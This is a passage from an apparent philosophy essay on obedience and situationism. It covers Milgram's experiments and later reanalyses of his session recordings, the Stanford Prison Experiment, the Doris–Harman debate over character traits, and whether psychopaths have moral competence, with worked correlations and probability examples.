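To separate the effect of each prod's wording from that of its place in the sequence, Haslam and colleagues gave 100 people an online task in which each person saw only one of the prods, repeated after every step. They picked an insulting word for each of 30 groups of people in photographs, beginning with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in a park. The appeal to science worked best. People who read that the experiment required them to continue went further, on average, than those who read either the polite request or the order. If orders in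 themselves provoked people to disobey, we would expect the order to do worse than "Please continue", but it did not reliably do so. The task also has little of the moral conflict that made Milgram's experiments interesting, because calling a family in a photograph "smug" hurts nobody.

Another reason the fourth prod failed, according to Grzyb and Dolinski, is that participants had been promised they could withdraw at any time, so telling them they had no choice broke the agreement and made them rebel. This explanation fits the modern replications well, but in Milgram's 1963 account, the only stated promise was that volunteers could keep their money whatever happened. Those volunteers would still have known that the prod was false, since nobody was holding them there. Grzyb and Dolinski add that a polite request from an authority can be a command in practice, as when a boss asks an employee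 whether they might "possibly" stay late.

In the free-choice version, where nobody told volunteers to raise the shocks, they hardly ever reached the highest level. In most other versions, the experimenter told them to raise the shocks from the start. His direction therefore made a large difference, even though ordering people to continue after they had refused did not. *Obedience without orders*, by the psychologist Stephen Gibson, argues for a broader idea of obedience that includes such cases. The failure of the fourth prod is good evidence that people don't do whatever an authority commands, but it doesn't show that authority was unimportant or that belief in science took its place.

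The volunteers who answered back knew that they could leave, and they did. We can't infer that the businessman was equally able to leave, because he may never have refused three times.

### What the recordings reveal

Recordings of the sessions show that the experimenter often departed from his script. According to *Meta-Milgram*, he went beyond the four prods in ways that probably influenced how many shocks people gave. Gibson found that researchers had overlooked a change in procedure in the voice-feedback version. The published obedience rates therefore do not all come from people who faced Milgram's standard pressure.

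The psychologist David Kaposi wrote in Medical Xpress (2021) that across 140 sessions the experimenter made almost no attempt to inspire the volunteers or coerce them aggressively. When he did argue, they tended to walk out. This is a problem for the engaged followership explanation if it requires an inspiring leader, though the volunteers may have already believed in science when they arrived at Yale.

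In *From Legitimate to Illegitimate Violence* (*Political Psychology*, 2026), Kaposi and David Sumeghy used 136 recordings to check whether volunteers had followed all five steps of the memory test: reading the question, judging the answer, announcing the voltage, giving the shock and reading out the correct answer. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that none of the fully obedient volunteers followed all five steps throughout. They broke the procedure in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, while those who eventually refused broke it in 30.6 per cent of theirs before they stopped.

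The most common violation among the obedient volunteers was to read the next question while the learner was still screaming. The learner couldn't have heard the question, so he was bound to fail and get another shock. According to the paper's figures, which Robbins cites in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, obedient volunteers talked over the learner in 28.7 per cent of the sequences with protests, compared with 9.4 per cent for the others. The obedient volunteers did this more often at every protest, so the difference can't be explained by timing alone, even though those who quit early missed the most chaotic part of the session.

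These results count against the idea that the most obedient volunteers were the ones most devoted to the experiment. Someone who cared about the study of memory would want the learner to hear the question. But a devoted volunteer who was flustered might still make mistakes, and Kaposi and Sumeghy accept that we can't know from the tapes what anyone was thinking. Robbins goes too far in concluding that the volunteers were not in an agentic state. A person who feels like somebody else's instrument may still be careless, particularly if the experimenter sits nearby and says nothing about the mistakes.

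Volunteers who talked over the learner's screams may have done so because the screams distressed them. A volunteer who felt nothing could have waited for the learner to finish, but one who could hardly bear the screams had a reason to hurry on to the next word. If distress was the reason, he was responding to the learner's suffering by protecting himself from it instead of stopping. That would be close to what Bandura called moral disengagement, except that the volunteer avoided the evidence of harm and did not need to redescribe his conduct.

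### The Stanford Prison Experiment

People often mention Milgram's work together with the prison experiment that Philip Zimbardo ran at Stanford University in 1971. As *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* explains, Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in the psychology department. Some guards became cruel, and he concluded that ordinary people readily adopt brutal roles.

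In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier used the archives and interviews with participants to challenge this account. He found that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and had not told the guards that they were also subjects. He also found that the records were incomplete and one-sided, and that participants were almost never completely absorbed in the situation. If Le Texier is right, we cannot tell how much of the cruelty came from the role and how much from guards doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Milgram could compare what people did when he moved the learner closer or sent the experimenter away, but Zimbardo ran only one version of his experiment.

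## Does behaviour that changes with the situation show that people lack moral character?

Nearly all the seminary students who were late walked past a man who seemed to need help, and most of the men in Milgram's first version gave every shock. From the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used such experiments to argue that most people do not have character traits like compassion or honesty, at least as philosophers since Aristotle have understood them. They drew on *situationism*, the view that people's conduct depends much more on their situation, and much less on their character traits, than most of us think.

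### The argument from inconsistency

Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Someone with a trait such as compassion will reliably act compassionately in the many different situations that call for it, including those that make it difficult.
2. Most people do not act that reliably, because what they do often changes with minor features of the situation.
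3. So most people do not have traits of this kind.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first has a long history. Aristotle thought good people would never behave viciously, whatever misfortunes they met, and we still praise people as "dependable" or "steadfast". If we call a ship's officer courageous, we expect him to do his duty on a sinking ship, even if we have only seen him in fair weather.

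In *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, Brink identifies three assumptions about traits that Doris thinks are common in moral philosophy. The first is *consistency across situations*, meaning that an honest person tells the truth in court, at work and in the pub. The second is *stability over time*, so someone who is honest about her expenses this year will be honest about them next year. The third is *evaluative integration*, which means that a person with one good trait is more likely to have others.

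Doris accepts stability over time and rejects the other two assumptions. He argues against integration with the example of Wirths, a war criminal who secretly treated Jewish patients after this became illegal and later served as a doctor at Auschwitz. One biography shows that decency and brutality can exist in the same person, but not how often they do.

Doris thinks people have *local traits*, which show only in a narrow range of situations. A woman might always help a stranger pick up dropped papers after finding a coin in a payphone, but never after checking for one and finding nothing. He doubts that many people have the broad trait of compassion, which should show in both cases.

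Brink distinguishes three claims a situationist might make. The weakest is that character matters less, and the situation more, than we thought. A stronger one is that character matters less than the situation. The strongest is that there are no stable character traits.

The most modest claim has good support. When Milgram asked people how strong a shock they would give in his experiment, they named about 150 volts on average, and nobody named more than 300. In one standard version of the experiment, volunteers went up to 360 volts on average.

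Hardly anyone defends the strongest claim, that people have no character traits. Brink thinks that Doris sometimes does, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006), which Doris co-wrote, rejects this reading and lists passages in which he says that traits exist. Harman once titled a paper "The Nonexistence of Character Traits", but in *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009) he says only that social psychology should make us less confident that it is obvious people have them. He thinks we commit the *fundamental attribution error*, explaining what people do by their character and overlooking their situation. If so, our experience of other people is poor evidence of their traits, much as a psychotherapist's experience with patients is poor evidence that the therapy works.

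Steve Clarke replies in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that there are good reasons to doubt that what psychologists observed in the lab is typical of how we judge people in everyday life. We usually know our friends for years before we call them honest. But Doris points out that we may have seen them in only a few kinds of situation, so even long acquaintance can mislead us.

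### How large the effects are

Unlike the experiments on hurry and obedience, some studies have observed the same people repeatedly, which helps us compare the influence of character with that of the situation. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren several chances to cheat, lie or steal in different settings. A child's honesty in one setting was a poor guide to the same child's honesty in another. The average correlation was about .23, so children's behaviour in one setting accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in their behaviour in another.

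In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel claimed that correlations between personality and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and another, seldom exceed .30. Later critics of traits raised the limit to .40. In *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, the psychologist David Funder argues that even .40 is not low. With a correlation of that size, someone whose predictions would be right half the time by chance could expect to be right about 70 per cent of the time.

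Funder and Daniel Ozer also converted the results of some famous experiments into correlations, so they could compare the effects of situations and traits on the same scale.

| What the figure relates | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hurry and helping | −.39 |
| Number of bystanders and helping | −.38 |
| Isolation of the victim and obedience | .42 |
| Closeness of the authority and obedience | .36 |
| Typical situational effect in social psychology | .21 |
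| A child's honesty in two different settings | .23 |
| Mischel's usual upper limit for personality and behaviour | .30 |

A minus sign means that people helped less as hurry or the number of bystanders increased. The effects in the famous experiments are a little larger than Mischel's limit of .30, but the typical situational effect is smaller, so if .30 is too small for character to matter, most situations don't matter much either.

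This comparison is rough. It favours traits by setting their upper limit beside an average for situations. The size of a situational effect also depends on how strong a contrast the experimenter chose, and making students an hour late might have produced a larger effect. The figures therefore do not support the claim that situations matter more than character, but they do not prove that the two matter equally.

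Doris opens his paper with the dime experiment, whose results amount to a correlation of about .85, twice as large as any in the table. A result so far above the typical effect of .21 is another reason not to rely much on that experiment.

### Adding up many observations

Because one act is a poor measure of a trait, the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that we should average a person's behaviour over many occasions, so that the accidents of each occasion partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how much this helps:

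r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between single observations, k is the number of observations in each average, and r_k is the expected correlation between two such averages. With Hartshorne and May's figure of .23 and ten observations:

r₁₀ = (10 × .23) / (1 + 9 × .23) = 2.3 / 3.07 ≈ .75

If we ranked children by their average honesty in ten settings, and again by their average in ten others, the two rankings would be quite similar. The correlation between the two averages would be about .37 with two settings in each, and about .86 with twenty. These estimates assume that honesty in one setting predicts honesty in another about equally well for every pair of settings, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

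Averaging therefore supports the ordinary belief that some people are more honest than others. If you are choosing a flatmate or a cashier, you want to know how someone will behave on the whole, and you can learn this from a record of their behaviour on many occasions.

Averaging over settings helps much less in predicting a single act. On the same assumptions, a child's average over ten settings would correlate at only about .42 with what she did in an eleventh. However many settings we observed, this correlation could not rise above .48, the square root of .23. Doris notes that Epstein himself admitted that predicting a particular act in a particular situation is "usually hopeless".

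Averaging does not prove that anyone is honest either. A correlation depends on how people compare with one another, so the most honest pupil in a class may still cheat in half of her tests. Doris adds that behaving well across many undemanding situations is not evidence of virtue. For example, a cashier may have a perfect record only because she has never been alone with the till.

A low correlation can also make people look worse than they are. Doris mentions that a disposition to avoid severe pain may be very reliable without distinguishing one person from another. Likewise, if nearly every child were honest nearly all the time, their rare lapses might follow no pattern, which would make the correlations low, but nobody would conclude that the children lacked honesty. The correlation of .23 is evidence against the honesty of the children who were studied only because many of them did cheat.

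### Perhaps virtue is rare

Many defenders of virtue accept that most people behaved badly in these experiments and say they never expected otherwise. Michael DePaul argues that the results would not have worried Plato much, because they are roughly what he would have predicted. If only a few people are truly compassionate, the few who stopped when they were late may be those people.

Doris answers that this makes virtue ethics less attractive, because much of its appeal was that it seemed to describe how ordinary people can become good through upbringing and practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that some of the experiments show people falling short of minimal decency, and we would not expect minimal decency to be rare.

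Some philosophers reply that virtue is a skill that takes long practice to master. But expertise is often narrow. The entry cites research in which experts on baseball trivia remembered material about baseball better than other people did, but had no advantage with other material. If moral skill is similar, years of honest dealing with customers may give a shopkeeper something very like Doris's local traits, without teaching him to be brave or even to be honest with his wife.

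Saying that virtue is rare may defend virtue ethics, but it accepts Doris's conclusion that most people lack virtuous character. Brink defends most people better by replying that virtue comes in degrees. Even if few people are perfectly honest or compassionate, some may have much more of these traits than others.

Studies of cheating support him. *Who lies*, a 2018 reanalysis of 16 studies, found that people who scored higher on the personality trait of honesty-humility cheated less, and that this did not depend on the situational factors considered. The odds ratio was 0.53, which means that if one person has a 50 per cent chance of cheating, someone who scores a unit higher would have about a 35 per cent chance. Markowitz (2021) also found that personality and the situation both predicted cheating, but personality had a stronger effect in some situations than in others. We therefore cannot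 neatly divide responsibility for cheating between the person and the circumstances.

### The situation as the agent sees it

Two situations that look alike to an experimenter may look different to the person in them. A boy who would never copy from a classmate may keep a coin he finds on the floor because he believes finders are keepers. An experimenter who counts both as tests of honesty will record him as inconsistent, though by his own standards he has not been dishonest. In *Errors about errors*, Sreenivasan (2002) argues that the experiments are inadequate tests of character partly because they leave out how the participants understood their situation.

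Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, argues more broadly that the experiments test for isolated dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, such as always stopping for anyone in distress, whereas character in traditional virtue ethics includes how people reason about what to do. A kind doctor hurrying to an operation may rightly walk past a man with a sprained ankle, and she seems inconsistent only if we ignore her reasons.

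Mischel later looked for a different kind of consistency. He, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright observed children at a summer camp and recorded how each behaved in several sorts of situation, such as when another child teased them or an adult told them off. Many children had their own stable pattern. One child might become aggressive when an adult scolded him but not when another child teased him, and another might do the opposite. Mischel and Shoda called these patterns *if-then profiles*. Two children with the same average level of aggression can have quite different profiles.

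The seminary students could have had such profiles. In one possibility we considered earlier, 10 of every 100 students would always stop for the man in the doorway, 37 never would, and 53 would stop only when they had time. Anyone who knew a student's profile could predict exactly when he would stop. But the correlation between stopping when unhurried and stopping when late would be only about .26, close to Hartshorne and May's .23. A low correlation therefore does not prove that individuals behave erratically, because it may simply be harder to do the right thing in some situations than in others.

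Doris can accept all of this, because an if-then profile is much like a set of local traits. A student who helps people only when he has time is predictable, but that does not make him compassionate. To defend his character, we would need to show that his profile makes moral sense, as the doctor's does.

The students who kept going because people were waiting for them may have weighed the man's need against their duty to be on time. But those who did not notice that he might need help cannot have done so.

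Doris also argues against philosophers who think virtue is mainly a way of seeing what matters. He imagines an epitaph: "his ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely". People's understanding of their situation can therefore explain some apparent inconsistency, but it does not explain or excuse all of it.

### Traits that something else outweighs

A person may also have a trait but not act on it. Jonathan Webber argues that a trait is a disposition to be *inclined*, with a certain strength, to behave in a certain way. A volunteer in Milgram's experiment might feel strongly inclined to stop but even more strongly inclined to obey the experimenter. Brink agrees that one trait can mask another, and adds that compassion may show in anxiety, regret or an apology. On this view, the volunteers' sweating and trembling are evidence that they had compassion,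 but too little to make them stop.

This weakens the first premise, since having a trait would no longer guarantee acting on it. It also makes traits harder to test, because if a tremble is enough to show compassion, hardly anyone will turn out to lack it. Brink accepts that a trait may have to show in behaviour often enough to count, and that how often is unclear. Someone who fails to act on his compassion whenever he is a few minutes late has very little of it.

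Brink follows Milgram in suggesting that the obedient volunteers were also deferential to authority. But we cannot infer a lasting trait of deference from one laboratory session any more than we can infer a lack of compassion. The recordings that Kaposi and Sumeghy analysed in 2026 also cast doubt on this suggestion, because the fully obedient volunteers broke the experimenter's procedure more often than those who eventually refused. If the obedient volunteers were deferential, they showed it mainly by continuing to press the switches.

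### Mixed traits

Christian Miller, writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, accepts that the traditional virtues are rare. He suggests that most people have *mixed traits*, rather than vices or only local traits. Mixed traits operate across many kinds of situation but lead to good behaviour in some and bad behaviour in others. A moral reminder or a pleasant smell might be enough to change how someone behaves.

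One of Miller's examples comes from a 2011 study by Lisa Shu and colleagues, who paid people 50 cents for each problem they solved on a test of 20. People who had no chance to cheat solved 8 on average. Those who could cheat without anyone finding out claimed an average of 13.22. They took about $2.60 more than they had probably earned, when they could have taken about $6 more. Miller asks why people who are willing to cheat don't cheat more.

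A mixed trait could explain this. Someone might want the money but also want to think of himself as honest, and so stop after a few false answers. But we cannot tell from the average whether individuals behaved this way. If about 44 per cent of people had claimed all 20 and the rest had been completely honest, the average would have been the same. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how many answers each person claimed.

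Doris could object that a mixed trait is just a collection of local traits under one name. That would be right if all we knew was that a person is honest in one setting and dishonest in another. Miller's account would add something if the same few motives explained the person's behaviour in both. For example, if reminding the same people of their moral standards reduced their cheating on tests, expenses and taxes, that would suggest that a broad trait underlies all three. Miller's view needs evidence of this kind. He says that he seems to be the only one who holds it so far.

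His proposal fits the ordinary sense that most people are neither saints nor villains. On his view, people who behave inconsistently because their traits are mixed would lack virtue, but they would still have a character that we could describe and perhaps improve.

### A tendency and a power

Both sides in this debate are mainly concerned with what people tend to do. A character trait is a tendency to act, though other tendencies may outweigh it, whereas moral competence is an ability to act that someone may have and seldom use.

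Brink relies on the distinction between competence and performance when he says that competence requires having the relevant capacities, whether or not one uses them well. If nine in ten late students walk past a man who needs help, this shows that students like them tend not to help when they are late, but not that they were unable to help.

Doris gives an example in which a colleague with whom you have long flirted invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. You value fidelity, but you suspect that you won't act on it after a few glasses of wine. Doris recommends that you decline the invitation, because refusing over the phone is easier than resisting temptation at dinner. Perhaps you lack the robust trait of fidelity, since you would give in if you went. But if you stay at home because you know this about yourself, you have still recognised a moral reason and acted on it.

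So evidence that people lack robust traits does not by itself show that they lack moral competence. It could do so if people failed to act well across a wide enough range of situations. Someone who did not help when he was late, when he had time, when he was alone or when the need was desperate would have no tendency to help, and it would be reasonable to ask whether he was able to.

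## Do everyday failures of concern show that an agent lacks a general moral capacity?

We seldom see anyone in so many different situations. Usually we see one lapse and judge the whole person by it. Suppose Priya's mother dies, and Daniel, one of her oldest friends, doesn't call her for two weeks. Priya decides that he is incapable of caring about anybody but himself.

She has inferred that he cannot show concern from the fact that he did not. That inference is sound only if anyone able to show concern would have shown it here, which is often false. Many of the seminary students who hurried past the man in the doorway would probably have stopped on a different afternoon. Daniel may likewise have had a deadline or a sick child, or been afraid of saying the wrong thing.

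People seem slow to accept this kind of explanation. Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982), in *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, examined whether people who read about the seminary experiment would then see hurry as an important influence on helping in similar situations. The readers generalised only weakly from the experiment.

We can also accept such explanations too readily. Every failure happens in some situation, so Daniel's defenders can always find something in his situation to blame. To choose between the two explanations, we need to know how strongly a given failure supports each.

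### How much a failure should count

Suppose that 10 per cent of people lack the capacity for concern and help a stranger only 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because somebody else has stopped first. Everyone else helps 10 per cent of the time when hurried and 63 per cent of the time when not. Darley and Batson found the last two rates, but the other numbers are invented.

Imagine 1,000 such people passing someone in need, all in a hurry. Of the 100 who lack the capacity, 95 walk on, and so do 810 of the 900 who have it. So 95 of the 905 who walk on lack the capacity, or about 10.5 per cent. We started at 10 per cent, so seeing someone fail in a hurry has told us almost nothing. If nobody is in a hurry, only 333 of the 900 walk on, and the proportion is 95 out of 428, or about 22 per cent. In general:

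P(lacks the capacity | failed n times) = 0.10 × 0.95ⁿ ÷ (0.10 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.90 × fⁿ)

Here f is the chance that someone with the capacity fails on one occasion, which is 0.90 in a hurry and 0.37 otherwise.

| What we have seen | Chance that the person lacks the capacity |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One failure in a hurry | 10.5% |
| Five failures in a hurry | 13% |
| One failure with time to spare | 22% |
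| Five failures with time to spare | 93% |
| Five failures with time to spare, then one act of help with time to spare | 50% |

One unhurried failure to help would be as strong evidence as about 17 hurried failures that an agent lacks the moral capacity. A single act of help is strong evidence that the agent has it, because people without the capacity rarely help.

The 93 per cent figure depends on the assumptions. If only 1 per cent of people lacked the capacity, five unhurried failures would raise the probability to about 53 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the five failures are independent. If a man ignores five people in the week after his wife leaves him, we learn little more than if he had ignored one.

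The example also leaves out people who can help but don't care to. Suppose that another 10 per cent of people are like this and also help only 5 per cent of the time, which leaves 80 per cent who help at the usual rates. After five unhurried failures, there is about a 48 per cent chance that someone lacks the capacity and the same chance that he has it but seldom uses it. These chances would stay equal however many more failures we saw, so we need other evidence to tell whether he is unable to help or unwilling.

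### Four tests

*Does conduct improve when the factor goes away?* If Daniel had a deadline and rings Priya the day after he meets it, the deadline probably explains his silence. If he still doesn't ring, this counts against him, though perhaps not heavily, because a new factor, embarrassment at having left it so long, may now be stopping him. The improvement also has to be a response to Priya's grief. If he rings because he has just remembered that she is about to fill a job he wants, we have learned nothing about his concern for her.

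One test is whether Daniel later judges his failure by the standard he applies to other people. He may say that he should have rung Priya, and that he would have been hurt if she had not rung him. Or he may say that she knows how busy he is, although he sulked for a year when another friend missed the funeral of Daniel's father. The first answer suggests that he recognises the reason he neglected. But it is weak evidence that he can act on that reason, because admitting a fault is much easier than avoiding it. Someone might even pass this test without feeling any remorse. *When empathy leads to aggression* cites research in which psychopaths correctly identified wrong actions but showed no guilt about their own.

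Daniel's response to a reminder or a reason can help show why he has not rung Priya. If his wife asks whether he has rung her and he goes straight to the phone, he had probably forgotten, or had not realised how much time had passed. If he hesitates, she might add that Priya is alone in the house and hardly anyone has called. If neither remark has any effect, a lack of concern becomes more likely.

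However, one failed reminder proves little. Reading the parable of the Good Samaritan did not reliably make the seminary students stop, but the parable is only a general reminder to help strangers. Telling the students "That man looks ill" would have been a better test.

*Does the failure recur across many varied and easy situations?* The situations have to be easy so that hurry, fear or personal sacrifice cannot explain the failures. They have to be varied because Daniel may just be bad at dealing with death. If he also ignores a colleague in tears, forgets his sister's operation and walks past a lost child in a supermarket, all on quiet days, his silence towards Priya looks like part of a much broader problem.

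What Daniel says afterwards is mainly evidence of what he knows, so we have to look at how his conduct changes to judge whether that knowledge can motivate him. This distinction matters a good deal when the person is a psychopath.

### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopathy looks like the clearest real example of a missing moral capacity. Clinicians usually assess it with Robert Hare's checklist, which includes shallow emotions, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and criminal history. Because the checklist also counts antisocial behaviour, behaving badly is partly built into the diagnosis. Psychologists have investigated whether psychopaths also fail to understand that their actions are wrong.

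The best-known evidence that people have a general moral capacity comes from a task for young children. The psychologist Elliot Turiel asked children whether moral offences, such as hitting another child, and conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to school, would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them or if they happened at another school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children can tell the two kinds apart by the age of four. They think hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, but wearing pyjamas is wrong only while there is a rule against it.

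In 1995, James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all in prison in connection with murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as most adults do, but the psychopaths treated the two kinds of offence alike. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths do not have normal moral concepts.

Twenty people is a small sample to support that conclusion. The psychopaths' mistake was also odd, because adult psychopaths tended to judge nearly everything forbidden, even wearing pyjamas. A prisoner who hopes to seem reformed might do the same, even if he knows the difference.

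In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) had 109 offenders sort acts into two categories. They told the offenders that half of the acts belonged in each category, to keep them from making a good impression by condemning everything. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts.

Levy (2014) replies in *Psychopaths and blame* that telling offenders how many acts belonged in each category made the task too easy, because they could use their intelligence to work out how other people talk about right and wrong. Intelligence did explain 54 per cent of the variation in responses, and offenders who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse. But knowing that half the acts are moral offences does not reveal which half, and sorting them at random would get only about half right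 on average. Levy's objection is therefore stronger as a doubt about how offenders distinguish the two categories than about whether they can.

The task may also measure something other than moral understanding. The philosopher David Shoemaker points to a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker, who used conventional offences that children thought were as serious as the moral ones. Ordinary children then failed to distinguish the two kinds. If that result holds, people who pass the usual version may be responding partly to how serious each offence seems.

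Others have used moral dilemmas in which killing or harming one person would save several. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 of these to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. All three groups were more willing to cause harm by impersonal means, such as flipping a switch, than by physical contact. The psychopaths' answers did not differ significantly from those of the other groups.

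The paper's title claims more than its results support. With 14 psychopaths and 35 ordinary men, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, nearly 0.9 standard deviations. The study also did not measure whether the psychopaths cared about right and wrong. They showed no significant rise in a stress hormone during a stressful test, but a man can stay calm under pressure and still care about other people. The other offenders also gave normal answers, although about a third had committed murder and nearly half had committed sexual offences. So psychopaths are not the only people who can answer moral questions normally and still do terrible things.

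Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you do it?", which is a different question from whether it would be right, and the difference may matter. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, reported that psychopathic traits were related to what people said they would do, but not to what they judged acceptable. This fits the idea that psychopaths know what is right but don't care. It fits less well with the results of Cima and colleagues, who found no difference when they asked what people would do. However, Tassy and colleagues studied university students, few of whom can have been much like the prisoners.

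Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of moral dilemmas and Kohlberg-style moral reasoning, with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was .14, so psychopathy accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in judgement. The correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

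Even the figure of .14 may make psychopaths' judgement look worse than it is. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as unusual, but many thoughtful people think that sacrifice is right. Fewer than one in ten participants came from offender or psychiatric groups, so the figure mostly reflects people with mild psychopathic traits, although the results did not detectably differ between types of sample. The analysis also excluded Turiel's task.

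Some differences in judgement seem to be real. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) found that people high in psychopathy judged frightening someone differently from other people, but judged causing physical harm almost the same. Cardinale and Marsh suggest that people can often answer standard dilemmas from general knowledge, without being sensitive to anyone's distress.

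Standard dilemmas also combine two things we might want to measure separately. Someone who would kill one person to save five may care more than others about the five, or less about the rule against killing. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people, used a method that estimates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a later review of research using this method, links psychopathy to weaker sensitivity to norms. In 2020 Larsen and colleagues found no consistent evidence of poor moral judgement in psychopaths, but according to a study quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology, they considered only dilemma studies of the older kind.

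Overall, psychopaths' moral judgement seems slightly unusual, but much less so than their conduct. Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in 2013 after reviewing studies that used six different methods.

### Knowledge or responsiveness?

Whether psychopaths are morally competent depends on which of Radoilska's two conceptions we use. If competence means knowing right from wrong, most psychopaths seem to be competent, or nearly so. Tieu (2012) defends a similar view in *Moral Competence and the Psychopath*. He counts only the capacities needed for moral knowledge and judgement as competence and assigns other capacities to performance. One of his reasons is that children and people with amnesia can make moral distinctions, even though they may lack the coherent sense of their past and future that some philosophers require for genuine moral judgement. On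 such a view, a psychopath who knows that theft is wrong and steals anyway could be a competent agent who performs badly.

If competence also requires being able to act on moral reasons, as we have assumed, the studies of judgement cannot settle the question. A man might answer every dilemma correctly even if no amount of need in others would move him. "Don't care" could describe him, but it could also describe someone who would care if he paid attention.

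Knowledge also comes in degrees. Levy has argued that psychopaths know that others condemn stealing, but that it seems to them no worse than double-parking. Victor Kumar thinks they grasp moral concepts only partly, and so make what he calls "proto" moral judgements. Some philosophers hold that anyone who really judges an act wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. On this view, a psychopath who feels no such motivation is only repeating what others call wrong, so no one can have moral knowledge without being at least somewhat responsive to it.

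Research on empathy tests more directly whether psychopaths *can* respond to other people. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a brain-scanning study by Harma Meffert and colleagues in which people watched clips of a hand being hurt and also felt the same kind of pain themselves. In most people, the brain's response to someone else's pain partly resembles its response to their own. In psychopaths, this resemblance was weaker when they just watched, but about normal when the researchers told them to imagine what the other person felt.

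Keysers and Gazzola conclude in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* that we should distinguish being able to empathise from tending to do so. They suggest that the tendency may better predict whether someone will make sacrifices to help others. This distinction is close to the one between competence and performance, and it might mean that psychopaths can empathise but seldom do so unprompted.

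That would be a result of the third test, since a prompt changed how they responded. But the prompt was an experimenter's instruction, and someone who empathises only when a researcher tells him to is a little like the man who would turn back for fifty pounds but not for a person in need. A torturer may also be very good at picturing another person's pain without wanting to relieve it, and a pattern of brain activity is only indirect evidence of what anyone feels. The psychopaths in this study may have had one part of moral competence, but we cannot infer that they had the rest.

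Calling someone a psychopath therefore does not by itself show that he lacks a general moral capacity. We would still need to see how he behaves when his circumstances and reasons change, as we would with Daniel.

### Could anything refute a claim of competence?

A critic may suspect that we can defend anyone's competence against any evidence. If Daniel ignores a friend, we can say he was busy, and if he wasn't busy, we can say he was tired or preoccupied. A competence that is compatible with every failure would explain nothing, because Daniel would behave the same way without it.

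Zhang (2018), in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, presents a related dilemma about what makes someone a morally responsible agent. If it is enough to *possess* what Zhang calls normative competence, the concept is useless in practice, but if the agent must *exercise* that competence, the concept no longer fits common sense. By the same reasoning, Aristotle's builder would lose his craft whenever he stopped work.

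The dilemma is much less troublesome if having a competence affects how a person would behave. Someone with moral competence need not always use it, but he must respond to moral reasons in at least some favourable conditions. We can look for those conditions and check whether he does. Failures are therefore evidence against competence. In the invented example, each failure made it more likely that the person lacked the capacity, by a little when he was in a hurry and by a lot when he was not.

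We can also test excuses by checking what they predict. If tiredness explains Daniel's silence, he should be more attentive after a holiday. If his friends say that he "wasn't himself", we should give that excuse no weight, because it predicts nothing.

The claim is also useful in practice. If Daniel can care about Priya but forgets, she could tell him that she needs him. If he cares but panics around grief, he might learn what to say. If he cannot care about anyone, she would do better to rely on somebody else.

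The critic is right about someone we only ever see in a hurry. We would expect almost the same conduct from him whether or not he had the moral capacity, so claiming that he has it explains nothing we have observed. We should admit that we don't know, and not credit him with the capacity merely because his failures are excusable.

We would have good reason to say that someone lacks moral competence if all of these things were true:

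1. He regularly fails to respond to clear moral reasons when he has time, knows what to do and would lose very little.
2. His failures concern many sorts of people and many sorts of need, and they continue for years.
3. Pointing out the need, or explaining why it matters, changes nothing unless a reward or threat comes with it.
4. Much greater need does not move him either.

Regret afterwards does not show that someone has the capacity, since he may judge himself correctly and never be able to act on the judgement. If only some of these conditions hold, he may have a more limited gap, like the professor who gives bad news badly. The last condition is often hard to check, because it would be wrong to arrange an emergency to find out what he would do. We may only be able to say that he probably lacks the capacity.

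### Indifference to distant strangers

Suppose a well-paid man, Martin, has never given anything to people in danger abroad. He has read about famines and floods for thirty years, usually with time to spare. He could give a useful amount in two minutes and not miss the money. Charities write to remind him, and he throws the letters away.

Philosophers disagree about how much people owe to distant strangers, but assuming Martin ought to give at least a little, he seems to meet the first condition. He also seems to meet much of the third, because thirty years of letters have made no difference.

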